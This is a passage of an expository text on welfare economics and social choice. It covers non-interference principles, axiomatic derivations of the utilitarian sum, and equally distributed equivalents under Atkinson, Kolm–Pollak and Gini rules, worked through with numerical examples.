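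A planner who finds non-interference attractive must still decide which changes it covers, and different answers lead to different rules. *Opportunities as chances* gives each person a chance of success between 0 and 1 and applies the principle when an obstacle multiplies one person's chance by the same factor in both options. Suppose the options are (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), with Ana's chance listed first. The sum favors the first option, by 1.3 to 1.2. If an obstacle halves Ana's chance in both, the options become (0.45, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7), and the sum favors the second, by 0.95 to 0.85. The product favors the first option in both cases. Mariotti and Veneziani use this proportional principle, with other conditions, to support ranking options by the product, which is the probability that everyone succeeds if their chances are independent.

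The Harm Principle covers losses of any size. In *‘Non-interference’ implies equality*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2009) derive leximin from this non-interference principle and two standard requirements, which Alcantud identifies as anonymity and strong Pareto. Alcantud finds the result surprising because the Harm Principle contains no preference for equality.

Suppose, for example, that the planner ranked (1, 9) above (4, 5). By anonymity, (9, 1) would be better than (4, 5). Now suppose Ana's utility, listed first, falls from 9 to 3.5 in the first option and from 4 to 3 in the second. She still prefers the first, so the Harm Principle requires (3.5, 1) to be better than (3, 5). But (3, 5) is as good as (5, 3), which is better than (3.5, 1) for both people. The planner therefore cannot rank (1, 9) above (4, 5). Replacing the Harm Principle with the Individual Benefit Principle gives leximax,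 which favors the best-off.

This weakens non-interference as a defense of additivity. The idea that Ana should not suffer for a change that concerns only her supports summing utilities only if "the same change" means the same number of units of utility. A planner who insists on that meaning has already accepted that differences in utility are what matter.

### The impossibility theorem

Accepting non-interference for both gains and losses would avoid the choice between them, but Mariotti and Veneziani prove in their 2013 paper that, in a finite society, any social welfare ordering that satisfies this principle and weak Pareto is dictatorial. According to Alcantud, the theorem holds even if the principle allows the planner to respond to a change with a tie and forbids only a full reversal.

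The argument is short for two people and the stricter principle. Suppose the planner ranks (3, 2) above (1, 3), siding with Ana. Non-interference allows Ana's two numbers to change, without changing the ranking, to any others that leave her preferring the first option, since a fall in both followed by a rise in both can reach every such pair. So (4, 2) is also better than (1, 3). Now suppose the planner sides with Ben in another conflict and ranks (1, 9) above (4, 5). Likewise, Ben's numbers can change from 9 and 5 to 3 and 2, so (1, 3) is better than (4, 2), which is a contradiction.

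The two options cannot be tied either. If (1, 9) were as good as (4, 5), it would be better than (3, 4), which is worse than (4, 5) for both people. But then the planner would side with Ben against Ana, who prefers (3, 4) to (1, 9). Ana therefore wins every conflict. If the planner had sided with Ben at the start, he would win every conflict instead. The planner cannot declare every conflict a tie, because a tie between (1, 9) and (4, 5) would make (1, 9) better than (3, 4).

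Such orderings exist. A planner who compares Ana's utility first, and looks at Ben's only if Ana's is the same in both options, satisfies strong Pareto and both halves of non-interference. The planner never penalizes Ana, and a change in Ben's situation cannot reverse the planner's ranking against him, because his situation never counts when Ana has a preference.

The theorem does not extend to an infinite sequence of generations. Alcantud's counterexample ranks utility streams by the lowest level to which utility keeps returning in the long run, and breaks ties by the first generation's utility. Streams that are identical from some point on always tie in the long-run comparison, so the first generation's utility decides between them. Alcantud applies the principle only to such streams. The first generation is not a dictator, because the long-run comparison comes first, but the rule is far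 from impartial. Dropping the tie-break makes the rule anonymous, but it then no longer satisfies weak Pareto in its full form.

### Separability and other related conditions

Several weaker conditions resemble additivity, and some egalitarian rules meet them. Separability requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility levels of people who are equally well off in both. d'Aspremont and Gevers defend it, arguing that it would be unreasonable for the welfare of such people to affect the choice. Separability follows from one-generation additivity, because changing such a person's utility level means adding the same amount to it in both options.

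Invariance to a common addition requires that the ranking stay the same when everyone's utility rises or falls by the same amount in both options. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* presents it as a weakening of the requirement that the ranking not depend on where each agent's utility scale has its zero. The table shows which rules satisfy these two conditions and Weymark's restricted axiom.

| Rule | One-generation additivity | Separability | Common addition | Additivity for equally ordered vectors |
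|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sum of square roots | no | yes | no | no |

Maximin violates separability because its ranking of two options can depend on the utility of someone who is equally well off in both. It ranks (2, 2, 0) and (1, 5, 0) equally, since Cleo's utility of 0 is the lowest in both. If Cleo's utility is 10 instead, it ranks (2, 2, 10) above (1, 5, 10). Leximin ranks the first option higher in both cases.

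The sum of the square roots of utilities, which applies when no utility is negative, is an example of what Blackorby and colleagues call generalized utilitarianism. These rules transform each person's utility before adding, and some give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Blackorby and colleagues value the separability of these rules because it lets a planner rank changes that affect only one group, such as one generation, without knowing how well off everyone else is.

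Separability therefore does not imply the plain sum. The sum of square roots ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), by 4 to 3. Adding 16 to Ana's utility in both options gives (20, 4) and (16, 9), and the rule now ranks the second higher, by 7 to about 6.5. Adding 16 to Ben's as well gives (20, 20) and (16, 25), and the second still ranks higher, by 9 to about 8.9. At higher utilities, the square root is closer to a straight line over an interval of the same width, so inequality matters less and the option with the larger total ranks higher. A planner who thinks inequality matters more among the badly off would welcome both reversals.

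## Why the two axioms lead to the utilitarian sum

In a society of two people, Ana and Ben, finite anonymity makes the utility vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally good, where Ana's utility is listed first. One-generation additivity preserves this tie when 1 is added to Ana's utility in both vectors, so the equal distribution (1, 1) is exactly as good as (2, 0), where Ana has all the utility. The full proof repeats this step with other numbers and more people.

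### Transfer indifference

In its general form, this step is transfer indifference, meaning that moving utility from one person to another without changing their total leaves social welfare unchanged. In symbols, if **u** and **v** differ only in positions *s* and *t*, and *uₛ* + *uₜ* = *vₛ* + *vₜ*, then **u** ~ **v**.

Nakamura derives this from the two axioms by finding an amount β that turns the vectors into rearrangements of each other when the planner adds it to person *t*'s utility in both:

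β = (*uₛ* + *vₛ*)/2 − (*uₜ* + *vₜ*)/2

Because **u** and **v** have equal totals, β = *uₛ* − *vₜ* = *vₛ* − *uₜ*. Adding β to person *t*'s utility in both vectors therefore turns *uₜ* into *vₛ* and *vₜ* into *uₛ*. Persons *s* and *t* now have utilities *uₛ* and *vₛ* in one vector, and *vₛ* and *uₛ* in the other. Everyone else has the same utility in both, so the two vectors are equally good by anonymity. Subtracting β again restores **u** and **v**, which by additivity are also equally good.

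For (1, 9) and (4, 6), β is 2.5 − 7.5 = −5. Taking 5 from Ben in both vectors leaves (1, 4) and (4, 1), which are equally good, so (1, 9) and (4, 6) are equally good too. The planner is therefore indifferent to whether Ben gives Ana 3 units.

The intermediate vectors in the proof contain only utility levels that already appear in **u** and **v**, so the argument still works if utilities cannot fall below zero or rise above some maximum. But it requires the planner to rank vectors that no available policy would produce, such as (1, 4) and (4, 1) here.

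### From transfers to totals

The road gives Ana, Ben and Cleo (9, 4, 2). If Ana passes 4 units to Cleo, the vector becomes (5, 4, 6). If Cleo then passes 1 unit to Ben, it becomes (5, 5, 5). Neither transfer changes social welfare, so by transitivity the road is as good as a society in which everyone has 5. The clinic gives (5, 5, 4). If Ana and Ben each pass a third of a unit to Cleo, everyone has 4⅔. Weak Pareto ranks (5, 5, 5) above (4⅔, 4⅔, 4⅔), so the planner must build the road.

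Blackorby and colleagues use the same chain of transfers for any number of people. Each person in turn trades with the last person until they have the mean, which takes at most *n* − 1 transfers and leaves the last person with the mean too. Two vectors with equal totals lead to the same constant vector, so they are equally good. If one vector has a larger total, its mean is also larger, so it is better by weak Pareto. The mean is each vector's equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it.

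Conversely, ranking vectors by their total utility satisfies the axioms. Rearranging a vector does not change its total, adding α to Ana's utility in two vectors raises both totals by α, and if everyone is better off, the total is higher.

The proof uses weak Pareto only once, to compare two societies that are each perfectly equal. A planner who doubts that a gain for the rich is always an improvement could still accept this use, because it only requires agreeing that everyone having 5 is better than everyone having 4⅔.

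The proof does not assume continuity, a condition common in economics which requires that small changes in utilities not cause sudden changes in the ranking. The sum is continuous, but this follows from the theorem. The proof does not assume completeness either, because once the axioms make every vector as good as some constant vector, any two vectors can be compared. In *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, Gustafsson (2021) emphasizes that a closely related theorem does not need completeness, since many philosophers doubt that every pair of outcomes is comparable.

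Someone with such doubts can still reject finite anonymity, which the proof uses earlier. Gustafsson observes that a planner who treated (0, 1) and (1, 0) as incomparable would favor neither Ana nor Ben, and so would be just as impartial as one who called them equally good. Finite anonymity therefore requires more than impartiality, because it rules out incomparability, and the proof depends on that exclusion.

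### Dropping one condition at a time

Each rule in the table violates one condition of the theorem and meets the others. None of them ranks the road first.

| Rule | Condition it violates | Road (9, 4, 2) or clinic (5, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Total with Cleo's utility counted twice | finite anonymity | clinic, 18 to 17 |
| Leximin | one-generation additivity | clinic |
| Sum of square roots | one-generation additivity | clinic, 6.47 to 6.41 |
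| Every vector is as good as every other | weak Pareto | tie |
| The smaller total is better | weak Pareto | clinic, 14 to 15 |
| One vector is better only if everyone gains, and all other pairs tie | transitivity | tie |

Dictatorship by Ana also violates only anonymity. It would build the road, though only because she prefers it.

To cover negative utilities, a planner can add up −*e*^(−*u*) instead of square roots and still give more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

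Anonymity and additivity alone make the ranking of vectors depend only on their totals, as the two rules that violate weak Pareto illustrate. Weak Pareto is needed only to establish that larger totals are better.

The last rule ranks every unanimous improvement higher and treats two options as tied whenever people disagree. It is anonymous because a rearrangement can never make everyone better off. It is additive because it depends only on each person's gain or loss between the two options. But its ties are not transitive, since it ties (3, 4) with (1, 9) and (1, 9) with (4, 5) but ranks (4, 5) above (3, 4).

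### Incremental equity

A planner could also assume transfer indifference directly. In the published version of their chapter, from 2002, Blackorby and colleagues present as new a characterization that does this. Their axiom, incremental equity, is that for every vector **u**, every amount δ and any two people *j* and *k*,

**u** + δ**1**₍ⱼ₎ ~ **u** + δ**1**₍ₖ₎

If a single person gains or loses δ, it makes no difference who that person is. Together with weak Pareto, this condition is equivalent to ranking by the sum.

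Incremental equity implies finite anonymity, since a transfer of 5 units swaps Ana's utility of 9 with Ben's utility of 4. It does not imply additivity, because a planner who prefers whichever total is closer to 10 also satisfies incremental equity. This planner ranks a total of 9 above 12, but if Ana loses 3 in both options, the totals become 6 and 9, and the ranking reverses. Weak Pareto excludes such a planner, which is why the weaker axiom is enough for the theorem.

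Blackorby and colleagues describe incremental equity as a kind of impartiality about increases and decreases in utility. It is much stronger than anonymity, which only requires the planner to ignore who people are. Under incremental equity, the planner also ignores how well off people are when deciding who should get an extra unit of utility. If Ana has 9 units and Cleo has 2, the planner is indifferent between giving the extra unit to Ana and giving it to Cleo. Few people who did not already favor the utilitarian sum would accept this as a starting point, so the axiom is more useful as a statement of what utilitarians believe than as an argument for utilitarianism.

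### Sorting and subtracting

d'Aspremont and Gevers reach the sum without transfers. Their proof starts with two vectors that have the same total and alternates between two operations. The planner sorts each vector in ascending order, which anonymity permits, and then subtracts from each position the smaller of its two entries, which additivity permits. With (9, 4, 2) and (5, 5, 5), it takes three rounds:

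- Sorting gives (2, 4, 9) and (5, 5, 5). Subtracting (2, 4, 5) leaves (0, 0, 4) and (3, 1, 0).
- Sorting gives (0, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 3). Subtracting (0, 0, 3) leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).
- Sorting gives (0, 0, 1) twice. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0) twice.

The zero vector is as good as itself, so the planner can work back to conclude that the original vectors are equally good. The proof never rescales anything, so it does not use d'Aspremont and Gevers's condition about the common unit of utility. Weak Pareto could also replace their strong Pareto.

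The theorem holds without transitivity if we slightly strengthen anonymity (Denicolò 1999, *A characterization of utilitarianism without the transitivity axiom*). This stronger condition is still weaker than ordinary anonymity and transitivity combined. An earlier version (Denicolò 1996, *A Characterization of Utilitarism Without the Transitivity Axiom*) also replaces strong Pareto with weak Pareto.

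Suppose that rearranging one of two vectors, while leaving the other alone, never changes their ranking. Each step of the sorting proof then preserves the ranking of the current pair directly, without a chain of comparisons through other vectors. Transitivity follows from the theorem, since the order of totals is transitive. The rule that ties every conflict fails this condition, because it ranks (4, 5) above (3, 4) but ties (4, 5) with (4, 3).

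### Avoiding sums of different people's claims

Gustafsson uses a version of the sorting proof for a different purpose. Philosophers such as John Taurek and T. M. Scanlon object to justifying a choice by adding up the claims of different people and comparing the sum with one person's claim. They can accept that saving two lives is better than saving one while rejecting the reason utilitarians give.

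Gustafsson replaces additivity with a principle about individual stakes. If each person would gain or lose the same amount in moving from **v** to **u** as in moving from **v′** to **u′**, then **u** and **v** are equally good if and only if **u′** and **v′** are. Full additivity implies this principle, which covers only ties. Anonymity is needed only for exchanges between two people.

Suppose a rescuer can give Ana 4 units of well-being, or can give Ben and Cleo a smaller benefit each, say 3. The argument for helping Ben and Cleo runs as follows:

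- (2, 0, 2) is as good as (0, 2, 2), because Ana and Ben have exchanged places.
- (4, 0, 0) is as good as (2, 2, 0), because the individual differences are the same as in the previous pair: 2 more for Ana, 2 fewer for Ben and none for Cleo.
- (2, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 2, 2), because Ana and Cleo have exchanged places.
- (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2), because Ben and Cleo gain and nobody loses.

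By transitivity, (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0). No step compares a sum of several people's benefits with anything. The planner still ends up with the same rankings as someone who adds benefits, but Gustafsson answers that some form of aggregation, however convoluted, can reproduce any set of rankings, so an objection to the rankings themselves would rule out every possible view.

The argument relies on transitivity more than it may seem to. Majority rule meets the principle about stakes, is indifferent when two people exchange places and satisfies weak Pareto. So does a rule that Gustafsson discusses in connection with the philosopher Derek Parfit, which prefers the option whose biggest loser loses least. Both rules depend only on individual gains and losses, and both produce cycles. Minimizing the largest loss reverses every ranking in the majority-rule cycle of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1)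 and (3, 1, 2), because in each pair two people stand to gain 1 and the third to lose 2. There are therefore at least two ways to compare people one at a time that do not lead to the sum, and someone who finds such comparisons natural must give up both to keep transitivity.

### Maskin's route

None of these proofs lets the planner use comparisons of utility levels. The economist Eric Maskin thought this informational basis "somewhat arbitrary". In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), he lets the planner compare both levels and gains. The ranking only has to stay the same when everyone's zero point moves by the same amount and everyone's unit changes by the same factor, a condition called full comparability. His other conditions are anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability.

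Continuity and separability imply that the planner transforms each person's utility by an increasing function *gᵢ* and adds the results. Anonymity makes these functions the same for everyone. Full comparability then requires the common function *g* to be affine.

Maskin's proof of that last step sets *g*(0) = 0 and *g*(1) = 1, and considers the level *m* at which *g*(*m*) = ½. Two people at *m* are then as good as one at 1 and one at 0. Because the planner can shift and rescale everyone's utility together, the same fraction applies between any two levels: the level *b* + *m*(*a* − *b*) always has a value halfway between those of *a* and *b*. The calculation has four steps:

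- The level 2*m* − *m*², which is the fraction *m* of the way from *m* to 1, has the value ¾.
- The same level is the fraction *m* of the way from 0 to 2 − *m*, so 2 − *m* has the value 3/2.
- The level 1 + *m* − *m*², which is the fraction *m* of the way from 1 to 2 − *m*, has the value 5/4.
- Halfway between ¾ and 5/4 is 1, so the level 1 must be the fraction *m* of the way from 2*m* − *m*² to 1 + *m* − *m*².

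The last step gives 3*m* − 2*m*² = 1, and since *m* is less than 1, *m* = ½. So (½, ½, 0) is as good as (1, 0, 0), which is transfer indifference again. Repeated halving and continuity extend the result to all levels.

Full comparability excludes the exponential rule, which adds up −*e*^(−*u*). The rule ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3), and shifting everyone's utility by the same amount never changes its rankings. But if the planner measures the same lives in units ten times as large, the vectors become (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.3), and the rule ranks the second higher. An egalitarian might reply that the unit is not arbitrary. Maskin mentions Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of utility below which misery dominates. If there is, a planner has good reason to rank vectors differently when everyone's utility crosses that level, and full comparability is too strong.

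Maskin's proof needs at least three people, because separability adds nothing to strong Pareto when there are only two. With just Ana and Ben, a planner could count the lower utility three times and the higher utility once. This rule meets all of Maskin's conditions, but it ranks (1, 1) above (2, 0), by 4 to 2, although both sum to 2. The transfer proof rules it out even with two people.

Continuity also matters here, unlike in the transfer proof. Leximin ranks (1.1, 2) above (1, 9), and still does if 1.1 is replaced by 1.01 or 1.001, but it ranks (1, 2) below (1, 9). This jump violates continuity, the only condition on Maskin's list that leximin fails. According to Blackorby and colleagues, Deschamps and Gevers found in 1978 that without continuity the ordering must be leximin, leximax, or one that always ranks a larger total higher but may break ties between equal totals. An egalitarian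 who accepts all of Maskin's other conditions can therefore keep leximin by giving up continuity. Some will find this easy to accept, since it is hard to say why a moral ranking may never jump. A planner who wants a compromise between the sum and leximin has to give up more than continuity.

### Harsanyi's route through risk

The economist John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism from choices between lotteries over social outcomes. If each person's preferences and the social ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the social ranking respects unanimous preferences, then it ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

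Suppose a fair coin decides between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ana and Ben each expect ½, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and (½, ½) for certain, and society must be indifferent too. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, then by expected utility theory the coin toss is as good as either, so (½, ½) is as good as (1, 0). This argument averages over chances instead of assuming additivity. An egalitarian will object to it too, but to a different step, the claim that the coin toss is only as good as (1, 0), since tossing a coin may seem fairer than giving Ana the 1.

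Harsanyi's theorem alone does not make the weights equal. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, add an axiom for conflicts between two people. If Ana prefers one of two lotteries as strongly as Ben prefers the other, and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries are equally good. This axiom resembles transfer indifference and makes the weights equal. To compare strengths of preference, they set the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, which they call an ethical judgment about how to measure well-being.

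Sen and Weymark point out that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between lotteries, and that many other numerical scales represent the same choices equally well. The choices don't show that the scale on which the theorem yields a sum also measures how well people's lives go, so that requires a separate judgment. The additivity argument avoids this problem because it starts from utilities that already measure well-being, but the planner then has to know what those utilities are.

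### What an egalitarian can reject

The proof is valid, so an egalitarian who thinks (1, 1) is better than (2, 0) must reject a premise. Rejecting anonymity, weak Pareto or transitivity would be an odd way to defend equality. That leaves additivity, and Gustafsson concedes that the corresponding principle about individual stakes is controversial for egalitarians. John Rawls's difference principle, read as a ranking by the lowest utility, violates it.

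The proof also shows more exactly where egalitarians disagree. The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good, and Ana then gains 1 in both. Because she is the worse-off person in (0, 1) and the better-off person in (1, 0), an egalitarian can consistently accept the tie and still prefer (1, 1) to (2, 0) after the gain. Weymark's restricted axiom allows additions only when they follow an order of well-being common to both options. It blocks the proof here because, before the addition, the two vectors always place the two people in opposite orders, except when there is no transfer to consider.

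Weakening additivity does little to avoid the utilitarian sum. The proof applies the axiom only to ties between two vectors that differ by swapping two people's welfare levels, and only when the welfare of one of those two people changes. A planner who accepts additivity in just those cases, along with the other conditions, must rank vectors by their sum. Even a slight preference for equality violates the axiom, so someone who thinks (1, 1) is barely better than (2, 0) rejects it just as someone who follows leximin does.

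The theorem is more persuasive for those with a separate reason to accept additivity, such as a planner who cannot compare utility levels. Critics of aggregation are in a harder position than egalitarians, because many of them already accept the anonymity, Pareto and transitivity steps to explain why saving two people is better than saving one. If they do not also care about equality, they need some other reason to reject the principle about individual stakes, which compares each person's gains and losses only with that person's own.

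## The equally distributed equivalent

The transfers that took the road's vector from (9, 4, 2) to (5, 5, 5) left social welfare unchanged. A planner who accepts the two axioms therefore thinks that giving everyone a utility of 5 would be exactly as good as building the road, and 5 is the road's equally distributed equivalent. In general, the equally distributed equivalent of a utility vector **u** is the number ξ for which

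(ξ, ξ, …, ξ) ~ **u**

Planners who reject additivity can also use this definition, because it does not involve a sum or a mean. If a planner dislikes inequality, the equivalent will usually be below the mean, and the gap between the two measures how much total utility the planner would give up for equality.

### Incomes and utilities

Economists first applied the idea to incomes. Aaberge and colleagues (2017) credit Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on the measurement of inequality with starting the modern analysis of the subject. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article. Kolm (1999), in *The Rational Foundations of Income Inequality Measurement*, dates his paper to a 1966 conference in Biarritz.

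Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have incomes of $10,000, $40,000 and $160,000, so the mean is $70,000. If the planner thinks this is exactly as good as $40,000 each, Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − 40/70, or about 43 percent. Society could give up 43 percent of its income and be no worse off if the rest were shared equally. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), economists' work on risk aversion stimulated Atkinson's approach. An inequality-averse planner would accept an equal income lower than the mean, just as a risk-averse person would accept a guaranteed income lower than the average of a gamble.

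Hugh Dalton had proposed a utilitarian measure of inequality in 1920, which Sattinger (2019) describes as one minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. If utility is the square root of income in units of $10,000, the three people have utilities of 1, 2 and 4, and Dalton's measure is about 0.12. Adding 10 to everyone's utility lowers the measure to about 0.02, although nobody's income has changed and the utilitarian ranking is the same. Atkinson's index stays at 22 percent, because the equal income that yields the same average utility is $54,400 in both cases.

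In the same example, the utilitarian planner accepts an equivalent income of $54,400, below the mean of $70,000, only because extra money adds less to the well-being of richer people. When the entries are utilities, the vector is (1, 2, 4) and the planner's equivalent is 2⅓, exactly the mean. An equivalent utility below the mean therefore requires a view about how to distribute well-being itself.

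### When an equivalent exists

Blackorby and colleagues call the equivalent "representative utility" and prove that every vector has exactly one if the social welfare ordering is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto.

The vector (1, 4, 16) cannot be worse than (1, 1, 1). If it were, then by continuity we could raise everyone's utility slightly and still have a vector worse than (1, 1, 1), which contradicts weak Pareto because everyone now has more than 1. For the same reason, (1, 4, 16) cannot be better than (16, 16, 16). Every equal society from (1, 1, 1) to (16, 16, 16) is at least as good as (1, 4, 16), at most as good, or both. By continuity, each of these two groups includes its boundary, so they share at least one level, and equality at that level is exactly as good as (1, 4, 16). There is only one such level, because weak Pareto ranks a higher equal level above a lower one.

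The equivalent also works as a score: **u** is at least as good as **v** exactly when its equivalent is at least as high.

Leximin satisfies weak Pareto but not continuity, and most vectors have no equivalent under it. For example, no equal society is exactly as good as (1, 2). Leximin ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1), because the worst-off person has 1 in both and the other person has more in (1, 2). But it ranks (1, 2) below (1 + *e*, 1 + *e*) for every positive *e*, because the worst-off person then has more than 1.

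No numerical score can reproduce leximin. For each level *x*, the score of (*x*, *x* + 1) would have to be higher than the score of (*x*, *x*), which leaves an interval between them. The intervals for different levels could not overlap, because leximin ranks (*y*, *y*) above (*x*, *x* + 1) whenever *y* is greater than *x*. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that belongs to no other interval, which is impossible because there are more real numbers *x* than fractions.

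Maximin, unlike leximin, is continuous, and its equally distributed equivalent is the lowest utility. A planner who ranks societies by total utility but breaks ties in favor of the worst-off has the same problem as one who uses leximin. Such a planner ranks (1, 3) below (2, 2) but above any equal society with less than 2 each, so no equal society is exactly as good as (1, 3).

### Why the equivalent is the mean

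Under finite anonymity, one-generation additivity and weak Pareto, every vector has an equally distributed equivalent, even without continuity. This is because the chain of transfers leads from any vector to an equal one with the same mean. Adding vectors together also proves that the equivalent is the mean.

The equally distributed equivalent of a sum of vectors is the sum of their equivalents. If **u** is as good as everyone having *x*, and **v** is as good as everyone having *y*, then by additivity **u** + **v** is as good as everyone having *x* + *y*.

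Now let the three people take turns in each position of the road's vector:

(9, 4, 2) + (4, 2, 9) + (2, 9, 4) = (15, 15, 15)

By anonymity, the three vectors on the left have the same equivalent, ξ. The equivalent of the vector on the right is 15, so 3ξ = 15 and ξ = 5. With *n* people, the *n* rotations of **u** add up to a vector in which everyone has the total of **u**, so ξ is that total divided by *n*.

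For a fixed population, the sum, the mean and the equivalent therefore always produce the same ranking. Their rankings can differ when the number of people varies. Three people with 5 each have a larger total than two people with 6 each, but a smaller mean. Blackorby and colleagues prove that when the ordering covers populations of every size and is anonymous, continuous and weakly Paretian, it depends only on each society's size and equivalent. The two axioms determine the equivalent but not how to weigh it against population size.

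### Atkinson's family

Planners who give up one-generation additivity have many ways to calculate an equivalent. Atkinson's uses a parameter ε, the degree of inequality aversion, and applies to positive utilities:

ξ = [(*u*₁^(1−ε) + … + *uₙ*^(1−ε)) / *n*]^(1/(1−ε))

When ε = 1, this formula divides by zero, and the geometric mean takes its place:

ξ = (*u*₁ × … × *uₙ*)^(1/*n*)

The mean of (1, 4, 16) is 7. With ε = 0.5, the planner averages the square roots 1, 2 and 4 and squares the result, which gives an equivalent of about 5.44. With ε = 1, the equivalent is the cube root of 64, which is 4. With ε = 2, it is 3 divided by 1 + ¼ + 1/16, or about 2.29. As ε increases further, the equivalent approaches 1, the lowest utility.

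The geometric mean violates one-generation additivity. It ranks (1, 4, 16) and (4, 4, 4) equally, since both have an equivalent of 4. If Ana, listed first, gains 8 in both, the vectors become (9, 4, 16) and (12, 4, 4), and the first now ranks higher, with an equivalent of about 8.32 compared with 5.77. The gain multiplies Ana's utility by nine in the first vector and by three in the second.

If her utility had doubled in both vectors, the tie would have remained, because both products would have doubled. The geometric mean thus satisfies a proportional form of the axiom. Other members of the family preserve rankings under different changes. With ε = 0.5, a ranking stays the same when the square root of one person's utility rises by the same amount in both vectors, and with ε = 2 it stays the same when the reciprocal falls by the same amount in both.

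How much inequality aversion a planner needs depends on the case. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between the suburbs, which would be better for a healthy child, and the city, where a second child could get treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives Derek Parfit's numbers for this case as (20, 10) for the city and (25, 9) for the suburbs. The suburbs have the higher sum, 34 to 30, and the higher geometric mean. Atkinson's formula ranks the city higher only when ε is above about 1.9. Someone who thinks that the parent should clearly choose the city, and that these numbers measure well-being, must therefore accept a strong aversion to inequality in general.

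Atkinson's formula also gives either no answer or a perverse one when utility is negative, as Nebel (2021) points out in *Utils and Shmutils* that it could be for a life full of suffering. With ε = 3, for instance, the formula would favor making such a life even worse. The planner could instead set zero at the lowest utility in any available option, but Nebel shows that the ranking of two options could then depend on which others are available. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and the planner can benefit both by 1 or Bob alone by 3. The utilities are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and with ε = 0.5 the first option is better. If the planner could also make both lives worse by 100, the same two options would become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the second would be better.

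### Kolm–Pollak and Gini measures

The Kolm–Pollak equivalent comes from the exponential rule, so it works with negative utilities too. With a positive parameter κ,

ξ = −(1/κ) × ln[(*e*^(−κ*u*₁) + … + *e*^(−κ*uₙ*)) / *n*]

For (1, 4, 16) and κ = 0.1, the average of the three exponentials is about 0.592 and the equivalent is about 5.24. If everyone gains 10, the equivalent rises by exactly 10, so rankings stay the same. A gain for Ana alone can change the rankings.

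*Measuring Economic Inequalities* distinguishes relative indices, associated with Atkinson's formula, from absolute ones, associated with the Kolm–Pollak formula. Doubling every utility doubles Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, so the proportional loss from inequality stays the same. The Kolm–Pollak formula measures inequality by the absolute gaps between people, so doubling every utility increases measured inequality.

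Gini-type measures weight people by their rank. In the family that Blackorby and colleagues describe, the *i*-th best-off person has a weight proportional to *i*^δ − (*i* − 1)^δ. With δ = 1 the weights are equal, and as δ increases the rule approaches maximin. With δ = 2 and three people, the weights are 5/9 for the worst-off, 3/9 for the middle person and 1/9 for the best-off:

(5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 16) / 9 ≈ 3.67

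With Gini weights, the equally distributed equivalent is the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the most familiar index of inequality. The equivalent doubles when everyone's utility doubles and rises by 10 when everyone gains 10, so rank-weighted rules fit both relative and absolute views of inequality. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* extends this point to intermediate views.

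Gini measures satisfy additivity for equally ordered vectors. Under the Gini measure, the vector (1, 4, 16) is as good as (3.67, 3.67, 3.67). If Cleo, the best-off person in the first vector, gains 8 in both, the vectors remain equally good, each with an equivalent of about 4.56. If Ana, the worst-off person in the first vector, gains 8 in both instead, she becomes the second-best-off there, and the vectors are no longer equally good because the first has an equivalent of 7 and the second about 4.56.

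| Rule | Equivalent of (1, 4, 16) | Changes that preserve every ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | the same amount for one person |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 5.44 | the same amount added to the square root of one person's utility |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.1 | 5.24 | the same amount for everyone |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 4 | the same multiple for one person |
| Gini, δ = 2 | 3.67 | amounts that follow an order of well-being common to both vectors |
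| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 2.29 | the same reduction in the reciprocal of one person's utility |

The Gini rule also differs from the others when the planner summarises part of the population. Under the geometric mean, Ana and Ben's utilities of 1 and 4 have an equivalent of 2, and replacing both with 2 gives (2, 2, 16), whose equivalent is still 4. Under the Gini rule, the pair's equivalent is 1.75, and replacing both utilities with 1.75 lowers the overall equivalent from 3.67 to 3.33. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, if the ordering for every population size is anonymous, continuous and strongly Paretian, the planner can always replace a group's utilities with the group's equivalent without changing the overall equivalent if and only if the rule adds up transformed utilities, with the same transformation for every size. The mean is one such rule, so a planner who knows only some generations'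 utilities can fill in the rest with their mean.

### The cost of inequality

Any rule with an equivalent also provides a measure of equality, ξ/μ, where μ is the mean. *Tax Salience* (2026), a paper on the economics of taxation, proves that this is the only measure with two natural properties: it equals 1 when everyone has the same, and multiplying it by the mean ranks distributions exactly as social welfare does. The proof uses the fact that a distribution is exactly as good as the equal one in which everyone has ξ, so the measure times the mean must be the same for both. This product is 1 × ξ for the equal distribution, so the measure must be ξ/μ for the original.

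The loss from inequality can also be expressed as a difference. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a "Decomposition Theorem" that covers every continuous, anonymous and strongly Paretian ranking under which a transfer that narrows the gap between two people is an improvement. Any such ranking can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. For (1, 4, 16) and the geometric mean, the total is 21 and three times the equivalent is 12, so the loss is 9. Under finite anonymity and one-generation additivity, the loss is always zero.

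The subtraction can make one ranking look like two different moral views. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more for people who are worse off, whatever others have, and they add up transformed utilities. Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself and weigh it against the total. Both views can give the same ranking, so we can't tell from the formula alone which justification a planner has in mind.

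### Inequality aversion in the rule or in the scale

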